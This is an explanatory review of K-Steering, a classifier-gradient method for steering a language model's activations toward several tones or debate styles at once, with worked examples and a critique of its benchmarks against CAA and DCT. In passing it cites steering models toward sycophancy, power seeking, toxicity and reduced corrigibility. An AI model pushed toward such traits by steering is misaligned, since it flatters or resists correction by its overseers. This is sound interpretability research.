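# K-Steering: Steering a Language Model Toward Several Behaviors at Once (Oozeer et al., 2025)

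## The problem of combining behaviors, and how K-Steering approaches it

K-Steering changes several aspects of a large language model's behavior at once while the model is running. An operator might want answers that are both casual and concise, for example, and less like those of a technical expert. *Beyond Linear Steering* (Oozeer, Marks and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method as an alternative to the usual technique, which adds fixed lists of numbers to the model's internal state. Both are forms of activation steering. Developers more often shape a model's behavior by retraining it or by writing instructions into its prompt. Retraining needs data and computing power, and it builds one profile of behavior into the model. Steering leaves the trained model unchanged, and an operator can switch the steering on or off, or adjust its strength, for each request.

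### Activations and steering vectors

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has an activation, a list of numbers that is a few thousand long in models of the size discussed here. Each layer computes something from the activations and adds the result back, so an activation is a running sum of what all the earlier layers have contributed. *Steering smarter*, an explainer for practitioners by Abdullah and Mahajani, a K-Steering co-author and a colleague, compares this running sum (the "residual stream") to a channel through which the layers communicate. The activations change with each input, while the model's weights stay fixed. After the last layer, the model converts the final activation into probabilities for the next token. Altering an activation halfway up the stack changes everything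 that later layers compute from it.

A list of numbers is also a point in space, with one dimension for each number, and a change to the list is an arrow from one point to another. A steering vector is an arrow of this kind, which the operator adds to the activations at some chosen layer in order to strengthen a behavior:

a′ = a + αv

Here a is the original activation, v the steering vector, and α the steering strength, a number that scales how far the activation moves. A negative α weakens the behavior.

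Everything then depends on finding a good v. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) sorts the existing recipes mainly by how many contrasting examples they use and where in the model they read the activations. The simplest recipe, Activation Addition or ActAdd, runs two contrasting prompts through the model and subtracts one activation from the other. A single pair gives a noisy vector, because two prompts differ in more than the one thing of interest. Contrastive activation addition (CAA), the main linear baseline for K-Steering, averages over many pairs:

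v = (1/N) · Σᵢ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

N is the number of pairs, hᵢ⁺ is the activation from the example in pair i that shows the behavior, and hᵢ⁻ is the activation from the example that does not. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, built their pairs from multiple-choice questions. The two examples in a pair differ only in the answer letter at the end, so the subtraction removes most of what is specific to the question. They then added the vector at every token position after the user's prompt. In one of their examples, a user proposes eating only dessert at every meal. Llama 2 called this a great idea when they added the sycophancy vector. When they subtracted it, the model declined to recommend the diet and explained why.

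Panickssery and colleagues found that large steering multipliers damaged the quality of the text, as judged by GPT-4 and human readers, so they restricted the range. This limit on strength matters much more when a single intervention has to produce several behaviors.

### What goes wrong when vectors share a layer

The obvious way to ask for several behaviors is to compute a vector for each and combine them. In the CAA baseline that Oozeer and colleagues use, the combined vector is the average:

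v = (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_K) / K

where K is the number of behaviors steered toward at the same time. If the operator wants to avoid a behavior, its vector enters with a minus sign. Averaging and summing come to nearly the same thing, since the average is the sum divided by K and a larger α undoes the division. So the fact that each vector gets only a share of the average is not in itself a reason for failure. The trouble lies in how the vectors are arranged in relation to one another.

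*ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi et al., 2026) measured how the vectors for different conversational tones are arranged in Llama-3.2-3B. It used ToneBank, a set of questions from the K-Steering paper that a model can answer in several tones. The cosine between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. At layer 14, the cosine was −0.45 between the concise and expert vectors and 0.46 between the casual and empathetic vectors.

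The cosine between two vectors determines how much of each one's push remains when they are averaged. If both vectors have length 1 and their cosine is c, their average moves the activation (1 + c)/2 along each of them. Perpendicular vectors thus each keep half of their solo push, while concise and expert keep only about 27%, because each partly undoes the other. Raising α can restore the full push for both, but the activation must then move about 1.9 times as far as it would for one behavior alone, compared with 1.4 times for a perpendicular pair. The extra movement uses up the room below the ceiling. Casual and empathetic have the opposite problem. They keep 73% each, but every step toward casual also moves the activation nearly half as far toward empathetic, even when only casual is wanted.

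Part of the cancellation may come from how the CAA vectors are computed rather than from the model. Oozeer and colleagues compute each vector from 100 pairs, in which the positive example comes from a prompt for the target tone and the negative example from a prompt for any other tone. If the negatives are spread evenly over the other tones, the vectors for all the tones sum to zero, because each tone's mean activation is added once and subtracted in equal shares across the other vectors. The vectors must then partly oppose one another, and adding all of them at equal strength would have no steering effect.

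Vectors can also differ in length, and the longest then dominates the average. On a separate set of personality traits, Ghasemi and colleagues found that the longest vector was 2.8 times the length of the shortest at layer 7 and 1.4 times at layer 14, and that the trait with the longest vector varied by layer. Rescaling all the vectors to the same length removes that imbalance, but it doesn't determine how strongly to push each behavior. Unless the vectors are perpendicular, changing the strength of one also changes the effect of the others.

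The most cited experiment on combining vectors is by van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024), in *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*. They made CAA vectors for Llama 2 7B Chat for five behaviors: agreeableness, opposition to immigration, myopia (a preference for small rewards now over larger ones later), sycophancy and wealth seeking. They measured each behavior by how often the steered model chose the matching answer to a two-option question. Then they merged the five vectors in eight ways, taking the mean or the sum, with or without weighting by the best individual strengths, and adding or subtracting the result. They describe the outcome as "largely unsuccessful". Only myopia kept a substantial effect in the intended direction, and even then one of the subtracted combinations made the model more myopic than it was without steering. For opposition to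 immigration, adding the merged vector generally lowered the score and subtracting it raised the score, the reverse of the intended effect. Some combinations made the model give nearly the same answer to every question.

The same experiment had a more hopeful result when van der Weij and colleagues added each vector at a different layer, from layer 11 for myopia to layer 15 for opposition to immigration. Myopia and wealth seeking responded about as strongly as they had alone. Agreeableness and opposition to immigration responded weakly and erratically. Sycophancy did not respond, but its vector had hardly worked by itself either. The experiment tested only one model on multiple-choice questions, so it is weak evidence for a general rule that vectors do not combine. In *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) also call the earlier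 evidence mixed, and find that plain addition works better when the vectors are close to perpendicular and each is added at the layer where it works best.

One could also make the vectors perpendicular before combining them. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) reports that this reduces interference but does not eliminate it. In its example of warmth and sycophancy, the authors suspect that the interference comes from the data, because some texts written to display one trait also display the other. A geometric correction cannot separate two behaviors that are mixed in the examples.

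Sometimes the goals conflict. In *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025) give the example of a user asking how immigration has harmed the job market. If helpfulness is the only goal, a model may accept the premise, and if avoiding bias is the only goal, it may refuse to answer. When they steered a Qwen 2.5 model toward both goals by applying the same steering to every token, helpfulness dominated and bias increased. Their method learns how much of each fixed steering vector to apply to each token, whereas K-Steering doesn't use fixed vectors.

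### A classifier in place of fixed vectors

K-Steering trains a small network to recognize behaviors in activations, then finds a small change to each activation that would make the network recognize the wanted behaviors more strongly. Kirch and colleagues (2024) had steered a model along the gradient of a nonlinear classifier, but their classifier distinguished only two classes. Oozeer and colleagues extend the technique to many classes.

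The training data come from the language model itself. *K-Steering Core Concepts*, Martian's documentation for the authors' software, describes appending an instruction for one label (one tone or one style of debate) to a question, having the model generate a response, and storing the activations. In the pilot version, which Luke Marks described on the forum LessWrong, the instruction for the casual tone was to write as if texting a friend, with slang, contractions and short sentences. The activation at the last token of the response becomes the training example, labeled with the tone named in the instruction.

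The method does not check at this stage whether the response was actually casual. The instruction is still in the model's context when it writes its last token, so the stored activation can reflect the instruction as well as the style. CAA vectors made from the same kind of prompts have the same weakness.

The classifier is a feed-forward network that takes one activation and produces one logit, or raw score, for each label. It has two hidden layers of 256 units each. Every hidden unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative numbers with zero. The ReLUs let the best direction for a label vary with the activation, because the activation determines which units output zero. Without them, the network would reduce to a single weighted sum for each label, and the best direction would be the same everywhere. Oozeer and colleagues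 train the network for 30 passes through the data, in batches of 32. It has on the order of a million weights, while the models it steers have billions.

The paper calls the network a "multi-label" classifier, which in machine learning normally means that a training example may carry several labels at once. The term can mislead, because each example here has exactly one label. Training applies a softmax, which converts the logits into probabilities that sum to 1, and then cross-entropy, which penalizes a low probability for the correct label. The network is never trained on a response labeled both casual and concise. "Multi-label" does fit how the classifier is used, because the operator can select several logits when steering. The paper says that the classifier learns a joint representation of the behaviors and so handles their interactions more robustly than separate vectors do. The labels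 share the network's two hidden layers, but only the results can show whether those layers capture how two tones combine after training on one tone at a time.

### The steering step

To steer, the operator names the behaviors to strengthen and, if desired, some to avoid. These define a loss, a number that the step will try to reduce:

L(a) = − (mean logit of the target behaviors) + (mean logit of the behaviors to avoid)

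The gradient of the loss, ∇L, is a list with one entry for every number in the activation, stating how fast the loss would rise if that number rose slightly. Moving the activation against the gradient lowers the loss, which raises the target logits on average and lowers the others:

a′ = a − α∇L(a)

The altered activation replaces the original as input to the next layer, and the language model then runs as usual. Neither network's weights change. The basic method takes one step at one layer. The paper also tests repeated steps and describes a related procedure for removing a behavior.

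A classifier with two inputs and one hidden layer is enough to follow the calculation by hand. Suppose an activation is just a pair of numbers (a₁, a₂), the hidden units are

h₁ = ReLU(a₁) and h₂ = ReLU(a₁ + a₂ − 2),

and the logits are casual = 2h₁ and concise = 3h₂. Start from a = (2, 1). Then h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 1, so the casual logit is 4 and the concise logit is 3. Both units are on. The gradient of the casual logit is (2, 0), since only a₁ affects it, and the gradient of the concise logit is (3, 3). Their mean is (2.5, 1.5). With both behaviors as targets the loss is minus the mean logit, so the step adds α times this mean gradient. At α = 0.4 the activation moves by (1, 0.6) to (3, 1.6). Now h₁ = 3 and h₂ = 2.6, and the logits are 6 and 7.8.

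Both scores rose, but concise gained 4.8 and casual only 2. K-Steering also averages one direction per behavior, because the gradient of a mean is the mean of the gradients. These directions can again differ in length or point against each other, but unlike CAA, K-Steering recomputes them at each activation. In the pilot, one of three target tones disappeared with most combinations under CAA and occasionally under K-Steering. Luke Marks suggested that a single gradient step may not have captured the missing tone.

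A second starting point, a = (0.5, 0.5), shows the effect of recomputing the direction. Here a₁ + a₂ − 2 is negative, so the second hidden unit is off and the concise logit is 0. A small move leaves the logit at 0, so its gradient is also zero.

| Start | Logits before (casual, concise) | Mean gradient | After one step, α = 0.4 | Logits after (casual, concise) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 4, 3 | (2.5, 1.5) | (3, 1.6) | 6, 7.8 |
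| (0.5, 0.5) | 1, 0 | (1, 0) | (0.9, 0.5) | 1.8, 0 |

From the second point, the step does not raise the logit for concise. Adding the fixed move (1, 0.6) from the first row would have worked better, because it leads to (1.5, 1.1), where the logits are 3 and 1.8. As Abdullah and Mahajani also note, a gradient describes only the immediate neighborhood of a point. A fixed vector can move an activation across a threshold that the gradient does not reflect. So a direction fitted to the current activation is not always better than a fixed one, although a network with 256 units in each layer will seldom be completely flat in this way.

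The toy example also shows why the loss uses logits instead of probabilities. If casual and concise were the only two labels, a softmax would give casual a probability of 73% at the start and 14% after the step from (2, 1). Casual's probability would fall even though its logit rose, because the two probabilities must sum to 1 and the logit for concise rose faster. Logits don't have this constraint, so both can rise together. The drawback is that the loss also falls when the logits of unwanted tones rise along with the wanted ones, unless the operator lists those tones as behaviors to avoid.

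The step applies to every token position at once, although the classifier was trained only on final tokens. The printed algorithm averages the loss over all positions as well as over the selected labels. Oozeer and colleagues say this lets the step take the context of the whole sequence into account, but the formula does not do that, because the classifier scores each position from that position's activation alone. Averaging only divides each position's gradient by the number of positions. With 50 positions, each move is one fiftieth as long, and multiplying α by 50 restores it. Context enters earlier, when the language model mixes information from previous tokens into each activation. Unless the software compensates, an α tuned on short texts will move activations less on long ones.

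The same effect appeared in the pilot, where Luke Marks computed the loss over a whole batch (a group of texts processed together) and found that the workable α depended on the batch size. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, α could be about 50 for K-Steering and about 2 for CAA before the text lost coherence, but these limits tended to be very similar after controlling for batch size. Raw values of α are therefore a poor guide to which method disturbs a model more.

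The gradient runs only through the small classifier, not the language model. It gives the change to an activation that would raise the classifier's score for casual, which does not guarantee that the model will write more casually. The pilot's example steers Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct toward casual and concise, and away from expert, on a question about the structure of the human heart. The unsteered answer set out numbered steps. The steered answer called the heart "a pretty amazing organ" and likened the septum to "a big divider", which is plainly casual but not obviously concise.

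## The main comparison with linear steering

### The pilot

In the LessWrong post, Luke Marks compared K-Steering with CAA on 300 activations from layer 22 of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which has 28 layers. Each activation was steered with one of the two methods, and a separate classifier that neither method had used estimated the probability of each tone. For casual plus cautious, the mean probability of the two target tones was 0.12 without steering, 0.33 with CAA and 0.99 with K-Steering. Three tones were harder to combine. For casual, cautious and helpful, the mean was 0.12 without steering, 0.18 with CAA and 0.35 with K-Steering, although K-Steering reached 0.84 when empathetic replaced helpful.

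The gaps are large, but the separate classifier read the activations at the same layer that the steering changed. It was trained on the same kind of data and at the same layer as the classifier that K-Steering follows, so it probably learned similar boundaries and would give a high score whether or not the later layers turn the change into different text. Marks pointed out this weakness in the post and thought that measuring at the last layer or in the model's outputs might be more reliable.

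The pilot's mean of 0.99 is also impossible if its classifier's probabilities add up to 1, because two of them cannot then average more than 0.5. The pilot's figures may be sums rather than means, or its classifier may have scored each tone independently. Either way, they are not comparable with the figures in the paper.

### Questions, models and baselines

Oozeer and colleagues built two datasets because earlier ones mostly joined separate yes-or-no attributes that do not combine within one answer. GPT-4o-mini wrote the questions for both. ToneBank has 1,184 questions in 18 categories, such as nutrition advice and personal finance. The main text refers to six tones, but the appendix lists only five: expert, empathetic, cautious, casual and concise. The missing one is probably "helpful", which was used in the pilot and appears in one of the paper's later tables. Ghasemi and colleagues later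 reused ToneBank in an independent test.

DebateMix has 978 debate questions in 19 categories. One question is whether schools should abolish standardized tests. Some of its ten styles of argument are good practice, such as citing data or drawing an analogy. Others are closer to tricks, such as attacking a weakened version of the opponent's view or demanding that the opponent disprove a claim.

The comparison uses the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B. Mistral is tested only on ToneBank, so there are five pairings of model and dataset. Each pairing has separate scores for one, two and three simultaneous targets, each averaged over every combination of that size. DebateMix has 10 styles, which give 45 pairs and 120 triples.

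One baseline is CAA, with 100 contrasting pairs per label instead of the thousands used in the pilot. The other, deep causal transcoding (DCT; Mack and Turner, 2024), finds steering vectors without labels. It looks at how adding a vector at one layer affects a late layer, roughly ten or more layers above. The effects of most random vectors fade over those layers, so a vector with a lasting effect is probably important to the model's computation. DCT trains a small network with one hidden layer to approximate the relation between the added vector and its effect. Each hidden unit responds to one direction of the added vector, and these directions become the steering vectors.

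DCT uses no labels, so someone has to find out afterward what each vector does. Oozeer and colleagues learned 256 vectors over the last five layers of the model. For each label, they kept the vector that most raised a classifier's probability for that label on 100 samples, and for several labels they averaged the chosen vectors. They probably used the evaluation classifier for this, which would have given DCT an advantage, since the same classifier later scored the results. On the other hand, five layers is a much shorter span than Mack and Turner intended.

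### How the paper sets the steering strength

Values of α aren't comparable across methods, so Oozeer and colleagues run each method at the largest α that keeps its text coherent. They search for this value separately for each combination of labels, typically between 0.1 and 1,024. In each of 12 rounds, the model writes 20 answers at some α, and GPT-4o-mini rates their coherence from 0 to 100. If more than one answer scores below a threshold, the search continues in the lower half of the range, and otherwise in the upper half. For each combination, they use the largest α that passed.

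This is a sensible but rough way to compare methods with different units, and it tunes each baseline separately. The threshold lay between 30 and 60, and on the judge's scale a score of 50 means an answer that is a bit confused and rambling, so a method can pass even when it visibly harms the writing. The search is also imprecise, because twelve halvings of the full range leave an interval about 0.25 wide. That hardly matters if the workable α is near 50, as it was for K-Steering in the pilot, but for CAA, with a limit near 2, the chosen α could fall short of the limit by up to an eighth.

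The scores come from the evaluation classifier, which reads activations at the model's final layer. It has the same architecture as the classifier whose gradient K-Steering follows, but was trained on separate activations. Oozeer and colleagues also used it to choose the layer for CAA and K-Steering, picking the one with the largest average gain over 100 inputs. This comparison uses the basic version of K-Steering, which takes a single gradient step at that layer.

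### The results

The table gives the average rise in the target labels' mean probability, compared with the unsteered model.

| Model and dataset | K | CAA | DCT | K-Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, ToneBank | 1 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| OLMo, ToneBank | 2 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| OLMo, ToneBank | 3 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Llama, ToneBank | 1 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Llama, ToneBank | 2 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
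| Llama, ToneBank | 3 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Mistral, ToneBank | 1 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| Mistral, ToneBank | 2 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Mistral, ToneBank | 3 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| OLMo, DebateMix | 1 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| OLMo, DebateMix | 2 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| OLMo, DebateMix | 3 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Llama, DebateMix | 1 | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| Llama, DebateMix | 2 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
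| Llama, DebateMix | 3 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

Oozeer and colleagues write that K-Steering outperforms both baselines for all models and values of K, apart from one tie with DCT. But in their table, CAA also beat K-Steering for pairs of tones on Mistral, with a gain of 0.12 against 0.09, although the 0.09 is printed in bold as the winner. K-Steering still leads alone in 13 of the 15 comparisons, but two of those leads are only 0.01, and the table has no margins of error.

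K-Steering's gains fall to between 0.07 and 0.09 with three targets. Much of this drop occurs because the evaluation classifier ends in a softmax, which makes its probabilities add up to 1, so the mean over three targets cannot exceed 0.33. On DebateMix, the probabilities of the ten styles must average 0.10 before steering, so the largest possible average gain is 0.90 for one target, 0.40 for two and 0.23 for three.

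The softmax causes a more serious problem. A model the classifier rates 98% casual and 1% concise gets almost exactly the same mean as one it rates 49.5% for each. The score therefore cannot distinguish a blend of two tones, which the method is meant to produce, from one strong tone.

It is possible to calculate how well K-Steering would have scored by ignoring all but one of its targets. Suppose that steering toward one label raises its probability by G on average, and that there are n labels in all. The other n − 1 labels must together lose G, so each loses G/(n − 1) on average. If the operator had asked for K behaviors, the mean gain over those K would be

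[G − (K − 1) · G/(n − 1)] / K

For two debate styles, G is 0.56 and n is 10, which gives (0.56 − 0.06)/2 = 0.25. K-Steering's gain was also 0.25 when it steered toward both styles.

| Model and dataset | K = 2, reported | K = 2, one target only | K = 3, reported | K = 3, one target only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, ToneBank | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Llama, ToneBank | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
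| Mistral, ToneBank | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| OLMo, DebateMix | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Llama, DebateMix | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.15 |

The calculation assumes six tones for ToneBank, and using five would change the figures by less than 0.02. With three debate styles, K-Steering would have scored better by steering toward only one of them, picked at random. The same is true of Mistral on ToneBank. Only OLMo and Llama on ToneBank scored better than a single target would explain, and even there a method that always steered toward the easier target could have produced the result. K-Steering may still blend behaviors, but the main experiment wasn't able to detect it.

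### Does K-Steering resist dilution?

The paper also makes the narrower claim that K-Steering better resists the dilution caused by averaging several vectors. If so, its advantage over CAA should grow as targets are added. Averaged over the five pairings, K-Steering's gain falls from 0.42 with one target to 0.08 with three, and CAA's falls from 0.18 to 0.04, so both keep about a fifth of their one-target gain.

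That comparison depends heavily on one strange pairing of model and dataset, Llama with DebateMix. There, CAA gained 0.02 with one style, 0.07 with two and 0.08 with three, so it seems to have improved as the task got harder. Perhaps the search for α or for the layer went wrong in the single-style case. Without that pairing, K-Steering keeps 21% of its gain and CAA keeps 12%, which would support the claim. The support is weak, though, because a change of 0.01 in a few cells would move these percentages noticeably.

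K-Steering's lead is clearest at K = 1, when it steers toward a single behavior. Oozeer and colleagues found the same on more conventional behaviors, using prompts from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Their evaluation classifier scored K-Steering higher than CAA on all four behaviors: 0.52 against 0.36 for bias, 0.43 against 0.37 for refusal, 0.52 against 0.41 for toxicity, and 0.57 against 0.49 for unhelpfulness. DCT scored lower than both on all four, from 0.04 to 0.35. These results suggest that a direction fitted to each activation can beat a fixed vector for a single behavior, but they don't show how either handles interference between behaviors.

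### Whether the evaluation classifier favors K-Steering

All of these scores come from a classifier with the same design as the one K-Steering uses to compute its gradient. This evaluation might therefore favor K-Steering over CAA and DCT, which do not use a classifier's gradient. The two classifiers could make the same errors, in which case a change that one misclassifies would also be misclassified by the other.

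To guard against this, Oozeer and colleagues trained the evaluation classifier on held-out data, had it read a different layer from the steering classifier, and never used its gradient for steering. These measures rule out the crudest form of the problem. But an activation is a running sum, so whatever steering adds at one layer is still present at the final layer unless later layers cancel it. The final-layer evaluation classifier could detect that addition directly, even if the model's choice of words hardly changed. Both classifiers may also respond partly to traces of the tone instructions in their training data. Oozeer and colleagues also used the evaluation classifier to choose which layer to steer.

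As an independent check on the text itself, Oozeer and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rate 100 answers from each method for the presence of the target behaviors. They did this for each model, dataset and K, using the combination of labels with the largest difference between K-Steering and CAA on the evaluation classifier. The main text describes this as a comparison with unsteered answers, but in the appendix's prompt, the judge sees a single answer and scores it from 0 to 10. The table gives the average scores, rescaled to 0–1, with K-Steering first and CAA second.

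| K | OLMo, ToneBank | Llama, ToneBank | Mistral, ToneBank | OLMo, DebateMix | Llama, DebateMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.28 / 0.07 | 0.37 / 0.36 | 0.51 / 0.36 | 0.37 / 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.26 / 0.14 | 0.24 / 0.23 | 0.25 / 0.27 | 0.28 / 0.25 | 0.33 / 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.28 / 0.26 | 0.29 / 0.33 | 0.27 / 0.30 | 0.30 / 0.11 | 0.26 / 0.34 |

The evaluation classifier favored K-Steering in all 15 cases, and the judge agreed in 10. A judge choosing at random would agree in at least 10 cases about 15% of the time. Agreement should also have been easiest in these cases, because the classifier measured the largest differences there. The judge agreed in four of the five cases each for one and two targets, but in only two of the five for three targets.

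Oozeer and colleagues suggest that differences of less than 10 percentage points, which are common at K = 3, may not be visible in the text. This is plausible, and it means that a reader may not notice the gains at K = 3. The judge scores both methods around 0.3 there, and a score of 0.5 means that the behaviors are somewhat present but not salient.

The judge's ratings don't support the claim about dilution either. As the number of targets rose from one to three, K-Steering's average rating fell from 0.35 to 0.28, while CAA's stayed at 0.27. The comparison is loose because the combinations differ from row to row, but the paper's abstract and introduction cite the judge's ratings as supporting evidence.

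### Side effects on general knowledge

Oozeer and colleagues used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, to test whether steering a model's tone makes it worse at answering questions. They took the first three questions from each subject, 171 in all, and put three worked examples before each question. Averaged over the tone combinations of each size, K-Steering's accuracy always equaled the unsteered accuracy, which was 57.9% for OLMo and 57.3% for Llama. CAA matched the unsteered accuracy only with single tones on OLMo, and its average for pairs of tones on Llama was 52.8%. Among the combinations the paper lists individually, CAA's worst result was for cautious plus empathetic on Llama, where the model got 75 questions right, compared with 98 with K-Steering.

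The results are good for K-Steering, but its accuracy matches the unsteered model's so exactly that it is unclear how much steering took place. With K-Steering, a fixed α may move activations less on long texts, and the exam prompts, which include three worked examples, are much longer than ToneBank questions. CAA adds its vector at full strength regardless of length. If the exam test reused the α values from ToneBank, K-Steering may have preserved accuracy partly because it barely changed the model. Measuring the tones on the same exam prompts would show whether this happened, but the paper reports only accuracy.

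## Several layers, several steps and removing a behavior

In the main comparison, K-Steering took one gradient step at one layer. This is closer to adding vectors than the contrast with linear steering suggests, because it still averages one direction per behavior. At any given activation, the step toward casual and concise together is exactly halfway between the step toward casual and the step toward concise. Averaging adds no interaction between behaviors, so any interaction must come from what the classifier learned about each label.

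### What is nonlinear

K-Steering's directions, unlike CAA's, depend on the activation, but they change only when a hidden unit of the classifier switches on or off. One-step K-Steering therefore resembles a large collection of steering vectors, with the current activation determining which one applies. These vectors vary in length, so the same α moves some tokens farther than others. Oozeer and colleagues call a single step "a linear intervention along the tangent direction" and rely on repeated steps to make the steering nonlinear.

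When the method takes several steps, it recomputes the gradient after each one. An optional decay rate γ shortens each successive step, so step k, counting from zero, has strength αγᵏ. The toy network from earlier, whose second hidden unit stays off until a₁ + a₂ exceeds 2, shows what repeated steps can add. The targets are again casual and concise, with α = 1 and no decay.

| | Activation | Logits (casual, concise) | Next move |
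|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 0.5) | 2, 0 | (1, 0) |
| After one step | (2, 0.5) | 4, 1.5 | (2.5, 1.5) |
| After two steps | (4.5, 2) | 9, 13.5 | |

The gradient for concise is zero at the start, so the first step follows the gradient for casual alone. That step happens to activate the second unit, and the next step promotes both behaviors. Part of the gain comes only from moving farther. The two steps move the activation 3.8 units from its starting point, and a single step of that length would have ended at (4.8, 0.5), with logits of about 9.6 and 9.9 and a mean of about 9.8 instead of 11.25. The rest of the gain comes from changing direction between steps, and all of it goes to concise.

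Luke Marks had this kind of repair in mind when he suggested that several gradient steps might bring back a tone that vanished in the pilot. *Understanding the Theoretical Foundations of Deep Neural Networks through Differential Equations* (2026) describes adding a steering vector as a single Euler step, which follows the direction at the starting point for the whole distance. ODESteer, a newer method, takes several steps and adapts the direction along the way. Kunda, Kurz and colleagues object in *First-Order Steering* (2026) that ODESteer and similar methods lack a good procedure for combining behaviors. K-Steering has one built in, since the operator only has to add another logit to the loss.

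### The missing linear control

None of this establishes that nonlinearity caused the gains in the main comparison, because K-Steering differs from CAA in two ways. It trains a classifier instead of taking differences between means, and that classifier is nonlinear, so the vectors it adds aren't fixed. The obvious control is a linear classifier, with no hidden layers, trained on the same labels and used with the same loss. Like CAA, it would add an average of fixed vectors, but it would learn them by telling the labels apart. If it did as well as K-Steering, training a classifier would explain the gains, and the hidden layers would be unnecessary.

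Oozeer and colleagues did not run this test, and they list as an open question when and why nonlinear steering beats linear steering. Another useful control would be to average K-Steering's gradients over many activations and add the result as a fixed vector. Kunda and colleagues similarly average an activation-dependent direction over a dataset, and they report that the resulting fixed vectors control single and combined behaviors more accurately than existing steering methods. So a direction may not need to vary with the activation to work well.

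*Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) studies the question with a different nonlinear method. Barez and Abdullah worked on both papers. Curveball maps activations into a space where certain curved patterns become straight, adds a vector there and maps the result back, so the same vector changes an activation differently depending on where it starts. The linear baseline adds the normalized difference between the two classes' mean activations.

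On multiple-choice questions about behaviors such as power seeking, Curveball beat the baseline in seven of eight comparisons across two small models. For power seeking on Llama-3.2-1B, it raised the probability of the matching answer by 47 percentage points, compared with 16 for the baseline. On open-ended answers, which are closer to K-Steering's intended use, Curveball did better in three comparisons, worse in four and equally well in one. For rudeness on the same Llama model, the linear vector raised the judge's score by 86 points out of 100, while Curveball raised it by 26.

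Raval and colleagues also have direct evidence that the best direction varies. They clustered the activations from one behavior's negative examples, computed a steering vector for each cluster, and found that these vectors differed substantially from the overall one. But they did this for corrigibility (accepting correction) on Llama, where linear steering had scored slightly higher, 21 points to 17. So a method that follows variation in the best direction does not necessarily steer better.

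### Steering every layer

Oozeer and colleagues next steered Llama-3.2-3B at all of its layers together, using a classifier trained only on layer 14. The software supports this with separate settings for the training layer and the layers to steer, as shown in Martian's *K-Steering How It Works*. The paper gives two reasons to expect this to work. Later layers can partly undo a change made at a single point, which researchers call the hydra effect, and much of the information in an activation persists from layer to layer. Using the classifier on the other 27 layers also depends on this persistence, because its training data included no activations from them.

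These experiments use a different score from the main comparison. GPT-4o-mini sees an unsteered and a steered answer, decides whether the steering succeeded, rates its strength from 0 to 5 and checks that the steered text is coherent. An incoherent answer counts as a failure with strength 0. The score for a batch is

score = (average strength / 5) × (success rate)

If every answer succeeds with strength 4, the score is 0.80. If half succeed with strength 4 and the rest get 0, the average strength is 2 out of 5 and the score is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. Answers that get 0 lower both the average strength and the success rate, so unreliable steering reduces the score sharply. Unlike the evaluation classifier, the score measures the text itself.

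The task also changed, with each test steering toward one debate style and away from another, so there is never more than one target. The table lists the best score each method reached on six randomly chosen pairs. The first two columns come from steering every layer with a single addition or gradient step, and the last from repeated steps. "Reductio" means pushing the opponent's logic to an absurd conclusion.

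| Toward / away from | CAA | K-Steering, one step | K-Steering, repeated steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burden of proof / reductio | 0.80 | 0.80 (α = 4.2) | 0.80 (7 steps, α = 1.0) |
| Burden of proof / straw man | 0.80 | 0.72 (α = 9.4) | 0.79 (8 steps, α = 1.0) |
| Empirical / reductio | 0.80 | 0.80 (α = 3.4) | 0.80 (8 steps, α = 0.6) |
| Precedent / burden of proof | 0.80 | 0.81 (α = 3.8) | 0.77 (6 steps, α = 0.6) |
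| Reductio / analogy | 0.68 | 0.80 (α = 10.2) | 0.63 (3 steps, α = 1.8) |
| Reductio / concession | 0.79 | 0.59 (α = 6.2) | 0.57 (7 steps, α = 0.6) |
| Mean | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.73 |

With one step, K-Steering leads on two pairs (one of them by 0.01), ties on two and trails on two. The lack of a clear winner is surprising, as Oozeer and colleagues note, because K-Steering's single-layer lead over CAA had been largest on this model and dataset. Either CAA benefits much more than K-Steering from acting at every layer, or the earlier gap depended a good deal on that one layer, its calibration or the classifier used for scoring.

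The cluster of scores at 0.80 also suggests a ceiling. If the judge rates nearly every successful answer 4 out of 5, its scores can't separate two methods that both succeed reliably, so the ties are little evidence about which steers more strongly. Six pairs are also too few to tell.

The choice of layer for the classifier matters too. For steering toward precedent and away from reductio, the best scores were 0.74 with a classifier from layer 4, 0.52 from layer 7, 0.86 from layer 14 and 0.65 from layer 27. These scores show no steady trend, and they cover only one pair of styles. The best α rose steadily, from 0.7 at layer 4 to 25 at layer 27. Activations tend to grow as each layer adds to the running sum, so a classifier at a later layer can reach the same logits with smaller weights. Smaller weights produce smaller gradients, which probably explains much of the rise in α.

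### Repeating the step

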